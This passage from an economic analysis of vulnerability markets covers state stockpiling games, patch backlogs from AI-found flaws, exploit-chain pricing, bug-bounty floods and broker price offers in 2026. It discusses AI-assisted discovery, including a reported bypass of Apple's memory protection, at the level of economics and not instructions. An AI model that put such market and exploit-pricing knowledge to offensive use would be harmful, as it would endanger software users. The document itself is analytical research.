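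Rainer Böhme proposed contracts that would reveal similar information without anyone selling a flaw. One contract pays out if nobody finds a flaw in a program by a certain date, and another pays out if somebody does. If the first pays $100 and trades at $70, traders think there is about a 70% chance that nobody will find a flaw by then. Cheap AI search would help traders research these bets, but it would also make it easier for them to win by finding a flaw themselves.

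### Stockpile or disclose

Governments are on both sides, because an agency that finds a flaw can either use it or have it fixed. Anderson thought they would lean towards attack. He imagined the head of an American agency who learns of a new Windows exploit. Reporting it protects 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet allows operations against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency gets credit for its own successes, but its superiors will probably never hear about successful foreign attacks.

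*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models this choice as a game between two rival states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can disclose it or stockpile it, without knowing whether its rival already has it. If it discloses the flaw, the maker fixes it and both states score 0. If it stockpiles the flaw and the rival never finds it, the stockpiler gains 1 and the rival loses 1. If both stockpile it, their gains and losses cancel out. While the flaw stays unfixed, each state also loses δ, a value between 0 and 1, through crime and other harm to the public.

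In one version of the game, *r* is the chance that the second state rediscovers the flaw. Moore and colleagues plot the results for a range of values. For two equally skilled states, their payoffs imply that both will stockpile as long as

δ < (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

Moore and colleagues estimated *r* at about 0.1 for Windows, based on Ozment's data. Both states would then stockpile unless the public harm exceeded 82% of the value of having the flaw to oneself. If *r* were a third, Bagnall's rough figure for duplicate reports at Samba, the threshold would fall to 50%, and at 0.9 it would fall to about 5%. Duplicate reports to one project are only a loose guide to how often two intelligence agencies find the same flaw, but a higher *r* makes stockpiling less attractive.

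Above the threshold, only one state switches to disclosure. A state that knows its rival will disclose has nothing to lose by stockpiling, because at worst the rival also finds the flaw and has it fixed. More rediscovery could therefore stop one government from buying exploits while the other keeps buying. The remaining buyer would pay less, since its rival's disclosures would make some of its exploits useless.

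In a second game, the states can attack, and if both have the flaw, the first to strike wins. If the states are equal in skill and speed, both attack, however high *r* is. A slower state that would win the race only a quarter of the time attacks only if *r* is below one half. Otherwise, it prefers to disclose. Buyers that expect rediscovery would then want exploits they can use immediately, which fits d'Antoine's account of the half-day.

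Both games leave out third countries and failed attacks. In both, as in the Paddy example, the maker fixes a disclosed flaw at once. If the fix takes months, disclosure protects a state's own networks less, so stockpiling looks better than it does in the games.

### How quickly makers fixed flaws in 2026

Mozilla came close to meeting that assumption when its April release of Firefox fixed all 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Over the whole month, the company fixed 423 security bugs, compared with an average of about 21 a month in 2025, according to HEAL Security's *Mozilla Patches 423 Firefox 0-Day Vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos*. Despite the title, defenders had found most of these bugs, and Mozilla did not describe them as under attack.

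Mozilla also had early access to a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public, so for a while the defender had the better tool. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." But Axios's *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that in May Google described what may be the first known case of criminals using AI to find and exploit a zero-day. Google said the attack was stopped.

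Other open-source projects have fallen far behind on patching. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in them. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled to 4,458.

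These figures somewhat overstate the backlog. Many of the reports are recent, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check, so some are not real flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). But Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in all, most of which nobody outside the company had reviewed. Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human work of checking, reporting and patching.

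Slow patching changes the Paddy example completely. If defenders fix only a share *f* of the bugs they find, Paddy's secret bugs become

S = *k* × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × e^(−*dk*)]

With *d* at 10%, a fiftyfold speed-up leaves Paddy with 0.34 usable bugs if Brian fixes everything, 5.3 if he fixes 90%, and 44 if he fixes 12%. Even a small unfixed share prevents the collapse, because Paddy finds more and more bugs and Brian's fixes do not catch up.

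A flaw is worth less to a buyer once the software's maintainer knows about it, even before it is fixed. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company publishes an unfixed flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The company gave the growing risk that others will find the same flaws as a reason, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026). The new limits apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, when Anthropic will also start publishing serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline without a fix. An exploit broker can't sell a published flaw as a secret, but an attacker can use it for free until the patch arrives. Exploit prices could therefore fall while users become less safe.

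New code also keeps the supply of flaws from running out. If programmers add flaws at a steady rate and defenders search *k* times as fast, the number of hidden flaws settles at 1/*k* of its old level, not at zero. If AI also leads programmers to add flaws *k* times as fast, the number returns to its old level, but each flaw lasts only 1/*k* as long. The hazard rate that RAND measured would then rise even though flaws were no scarcer.

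So far, attackers seem to be gaining more from public flaws than from secret ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026; main figures reported in Greig, 2026) covers January to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740. Attackers exploited 141 of the newly disclosed flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. Google's researchers attributed the increase in exploitation to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days."

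Before 2026, the number of zero-days that Google saw in use was fairly stable, at 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechInformed. These counts exclude exploits that nobody has caught, so governments could be holding many more than before. They are also a poor measure of the flaws that AI finds for defenders. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic. It took this as a sign that the findings were less dangerous than advertised, but attacks would also be rare if most of the flaws were fixed before attackers could use them.

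In one of Google's examples, an AI agent from Hacktron AI, a company on the defenders' side, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and by the end of the week five more groups were too. Criminals who can exploit disclosed flaws this quickly have less reason to pay for a zero-day, unless their target installs patches faster than they can build the exploit.

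## Why bug reports and exploit chains can move differently in price

Finding a flaw is only one step towards something an attacker can use, so cheap discovery doesn't affect every product on the market equally. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) distinguish several products often lumped together as "bugs". Two of the three researchers work at Bynario, a security start-up.

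### Four goods from one flaw

The simplest product is an unchecked report of a suspected flaw. The flaw becomes a confirmed vulnerability once the software's maintainer accepts it as a real security problem. A working exploit uses that vulnerability, if only on a test machine. A maintained exploit chain gets past all the defences of a real target, and its seller keeps it working as the target changes. Upkeep matters because, as Ellis argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026), exploit buyers pay for durable access rather than for bugs.

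Many bugs never get from one of these stages to the next. Of the 112 real bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox, only 22 were vulnerabilities. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to write exploits and got two, or about $2,000 per exploit. Both were crude and worked only in a test browser with security features removed.

Checking also costs money. Pesoli and colleagues write the cost of each confirmed vulnerability as

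(G + V) / (N × s)

where G is the cost of generating reports, V is the cost of checking them, N is the number of reports and s is the share that turn out to be vulnerabilities. Suppose the Firefox search cost $10,000 and each of the 112 reports took an hour to check at $200 an hour, which is within the ranges Pesoli and colleagues consider. Each of the 22 vulnerabilities then cost about $1,470. Free generation would lower that only to about $1,020. If it also led people to send ten times as many reports with no more vulnerabilities among them, the cost would rise to about $10,200.

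Pesoli and colleagues stress that these costs do not set the price. A buyer's offer also depends on how useful and scarce the product is, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, what legal risks it carries and what alternatives exist. Cost matters mainly because it limits how many people can supply the product.

Prices for exploits in the same chain can move in opposite directions. Suppose a buyer values a phone chain at $5 million and needs three exploits to build it. If two of them cost $1 million each, the buyer can pay up to $3 million for the third. If AI makes those two easy to find and their price falls to $100,000 each, while the third stays scarce, its seller can charge up to $4.8 million, even though the chain is still worth $5 million to the buyer.

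### Substitutes and total spending

An attacker doesn't need a zero-day to get into a company if a stolen password will do. In Verizon's 2025 data, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches and by abusing passwords and other credentials in 22%. VulnCheck found that 71% of the flaws first exploited in 2025 were already public when attackers began exploiting them, while exploitation of the other 29% began on or before the day of publication. The backlog of unpatched reports will add to the supply of public flaws as more of them are published.

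Stolen network access is often cheap. VULONE's *Your Network Was Already On Sale*, a security vendor's study of criminal forums, found access to a $3 billion company selling for $10,000 and access to a hospital for $240. The broker Crowdfense offers researchers up to $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. At that top price, even without the broker's markup, the exploit is cheaper than buying access only if it gets the attacker into more than ten $3 billion companies or more than 400 hospitals. That is possible, since TrendAI describes campaigns that used a single exploit of this kind on hundreds of victims.

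If AI cut the price of the firewall exploit to $10,000, a buyer could recover that from one large company or 42 hospitals. Some criminals who now buy passwords would then switch to exploits, so a lower price could raise total spending on exploits. When the price halves, spending rises only if purchases more than double. If purchases grow by 40%, spending falls by 30%, and if they triple, it rises by 50%.

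Buyers of phone chains probably respond less to falling prices. An agency that needs to get into a well-protected phone can't use a stolen login for some other system instead, and it has little use for a tenth chain that does the same thing. If chains stopped working sooner, it would still have to buy replacements more often. Spending on ordinary exploits could grow because more people use them, while spending on chains would grow only if agencies' purchases rose by a larger percentage than prices fell.

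### Bug bounties with too many reports

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural experiment in how having more people look for bugs affects bounty programs. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), Zrahia and colleagues found that the influx of bounty hunters disproportionately increased valid duplicate reports and lowered the expected reward for valid work.

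Duplicate reports can rise faster than the number of hunters. Suppose ten hunters each have a 5% chance of finding a particular bug, and only the first to report it gets paid. On average they send 0.5 valid reports, and about 80% of valid reports earn a reward. With twenty hunters, valid reports double, but duplicates rise 3.6 times and only 64% of valid reports earn a reward. AI can have a stronger effect because it also makes each hunter more likely to find the bug. If the original ten each had a 50% chance, the maker would almost certainly hear about the bug, but four out of five valid reports would earn nothing.

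False reports add to the problem. Bugcrowd said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. According to 程 (2026), in *AI批量轰炸苹果bug赏金计划，审核团队已下线*, the curl project received 20 reports in the first three weeks of 2026, and none described a real vulnerability. Curl ended its bounty that January. Nextcloud, which makes open-source cloud software, suspended its bounty in April. In July, GitHub sharply cut its public rewards and opened an invitation-only programme.

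Apple raised its top reward, for the most serious attacks, to $5 million in October 2025. In August 2026, however, it began limiting ordinary reports by capping the number that could be open and adding a 30-day waiting period. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) attributes the cap to unvalidated AI findings that had flooded Apple's review queue.

Google paid out over $17 million for bug reports in 2025, a record and over 40% more than in 2024. The price per report may not have risen, because the total also depends on how many reports Google accepted and how serious they were. Google later changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the reports it finds most valuable. Pesoli and colleagues expect other large programmes to do the same, paying less for a report of a suspected bug alone and more for one with a reliable test, an analysis of the danger and a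 proposed fix.

Bounty platforms have also made reporting harder. Cantina makes researchers pay a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn their first reward. Oyama and colleagues model when such rules help the software makers they are meant to protect.

In the model, expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe bugs. The platform's rules impose a cost on researchers, who take part only if they expect to earn at least that much. Attackers don't use the platform, so they avoid this cost. When the rules tighten, some researchers leave and attackers win more of the races. The maker then suffers more damage but has fewer reports to review.

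In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Those who remain work harder, but the published figures imply that total search effort falls by about 60%. If reviewing reports costs nothing, the maker's total cost rises by 9%. The rules save the maker money only when the cost of reviewing exceeds about 0.21 in the model's units. This threshold is higher for makers that would lose more from a breach, so the rules are more likely to raise their costs.

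These results assume the maker leaves its bounty unchanged. A maker that keeps adjusting its bounty never benefits from the rules in the main example, because it could discourage reports by paying less. The model also covers only rules that burden experts, such as deposits. A limit that applies only to newcomers, like Immunefi's, may do less harm.

A new requirement to pay a deposit or supply a working exploit affects an expert much like a pay cut. Oyama and colleagues cite an earlier study finding that bounty hunters generally respond little to changes in reward, but curl's maintainer acknowledged that lower rewards put off some highly skilled people. If some of them sold to brokers instead, bounty cuts would increase the supply of exploits and push down their price.

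### What buyers advertise for exploits

Miller had to piece together his 2007 price list from private remarks. Some brokers now advertise what they are willing to pay, but actual sale prices can differ. A broker can reject an exploit, bargain the price down or advertise a large sum for publicity. Brokers may also pay more than they advertise. Sergey Zelenyuk, who runs the Russian broker Operation Zero, said his rivals were probably doing so, SecurityWeek reported.

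| When advertised | Buyer | Target | Top offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zerodium | Android | $2.5 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $5–7 million |
| March 2025 | Operation Zero | Telegram | $4 million |
| October 2025 | Apple | Most serious attacks on its own products | $5 million |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $5–7 million |

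RAND's 2017 range of $50,000 to $100,000 is for ordinary exploits, while the table mostly covers chains, so comparing them does not show a seventyfold price rise. Crowdfense still advertises $100,000, the top of RAND's range, for an exploit that gives a user with limited rights full control of a Windows or Linux machine.

The offers in the table don't form a continuous series either. In an email quoted by Cyber Security News, Zelenyuk said Operation Zero's $20 million offer might be temporary and that prices depend heavily on "the availability of the product on the zero-day market". Zerodium appears to have closed in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek also reported that the United States sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, which may have changed who is willing to sell to it.

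Brokers pay far more than bounty programmes because they are buying secrecy, but the gap depends on the target. TrendAI, which runs the Zero Day Initiative, compared Crowdfense's offers with the prizes at its own hacking contests, where the maker can fix the flaw. Crowdfense offers two to five times as much for a home router exploit and 20 to 40 times as much for a phone exploit chain. If AI makes secrets harder to keep, the price of a phone chain could therefore fall by a larger percentage.

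Criminals also advertise zero-days. The Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied adverts posted from January to October 2026 and found that 32% of the offers were for flaws in Microsoft products and 15% were for flaws in WordPress (Antipov, 2026, *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*). Most of the WordPress offers were for flaws in add-ons by other developers, and one seller bundled seven flaws. Some deals closed in less than six hours, whereas Desautels told Miller that a high-end sale usually took one to two months.

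BI.ZONE found that 77% of the flaws cybercriminals offered for sale had never been publicly described, according to CNews's *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Many may still be secret, but some may not exist, since nobody independently confirmed the sellers' claims. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) reports an $80,000 asking price for an exploit for the website software Joomla, but a single asking price can't show whether AI has made such exploits cheaper.

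### Whether rising offers mean discovery is still scarce

Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, argues that discovery is not becoming a commodity, because exploit buyers are offering more than ever. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells AI code analysis and so benefits if customers believe good discovery is rare. By his figures, the top broker offer rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now $7 million to $9 million. He accepts that a simple prompt to a public model finds many flaws, but says these are nearly worthless as secrets because everyone else can find them too. The valuable flaws are those only one party's tools can find. In AISLE's own comparisons, different analysis systems produced lists of flaws that barely overlapped.

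This fits the duplicate reports that Linux developers described, because those came from people using the same tools. But the price series doesn't show how the market has responded to recent AI. The $9 million figure matches Crowdfense's 2024 offer for a text-message attack that requires no click from the victim, as reported in Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits*. Crowdfense set that price two years before Mythos Preview, and its iPhone offer was the same when TrendAI checked in early 2026.

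Better defences can explain much of the earlier rise. When Zerodium first offered more for Android than for iPhone exploits, CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggested that improved Android security may have been the cause. People in the trade have also said that offers rose because exploits now take more time and are more complex. Zerodium's last known offer for an iPhone chain was $2 million, while Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million, but both offered $1 million for a Windows attack that needs no click. Comparing two brokers is rough, but a general shortage of people who can find flaws should have raised the Windows price too.

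Vlcek could reply that the remaining flaws are hard to find because defences have improved. The two explanations predict different effects of AI. If defences keep the price high, a model that helps attackers get past them could lower the price, even if buyers still want exclusive exploits.

Some evidence suggests this is happening. In September 2025 Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement, which protects against memory attacks and took five years to develop. In May 2026 the security firm Calif revealed that three people had bypassed it on a Mac in five days with help from Mythos Preview, according to 程. They combined two flaws to gain full control of the machine. The attack only works for someone who can already run code on the Mac, so it would be one part of a chain for breaking in remotely.

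Discovery has become much cheaper in at least one test on a hardened browser. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a trial of seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. Eight months before the report, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

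Xint sells AI security testing, and its trial measured discovery, not the cost of building an exploit. The company also knew there was a flaw to find. Pesoli and colleagues warn that finding a known flaw again is easier than searching a large program without knowing where a flaw is or whether one exists. Even so, a tenfold drop in two months suggests that a hard-to-find flaw can lose nearly all its value as a secret while a broker is still negotiating its sale.
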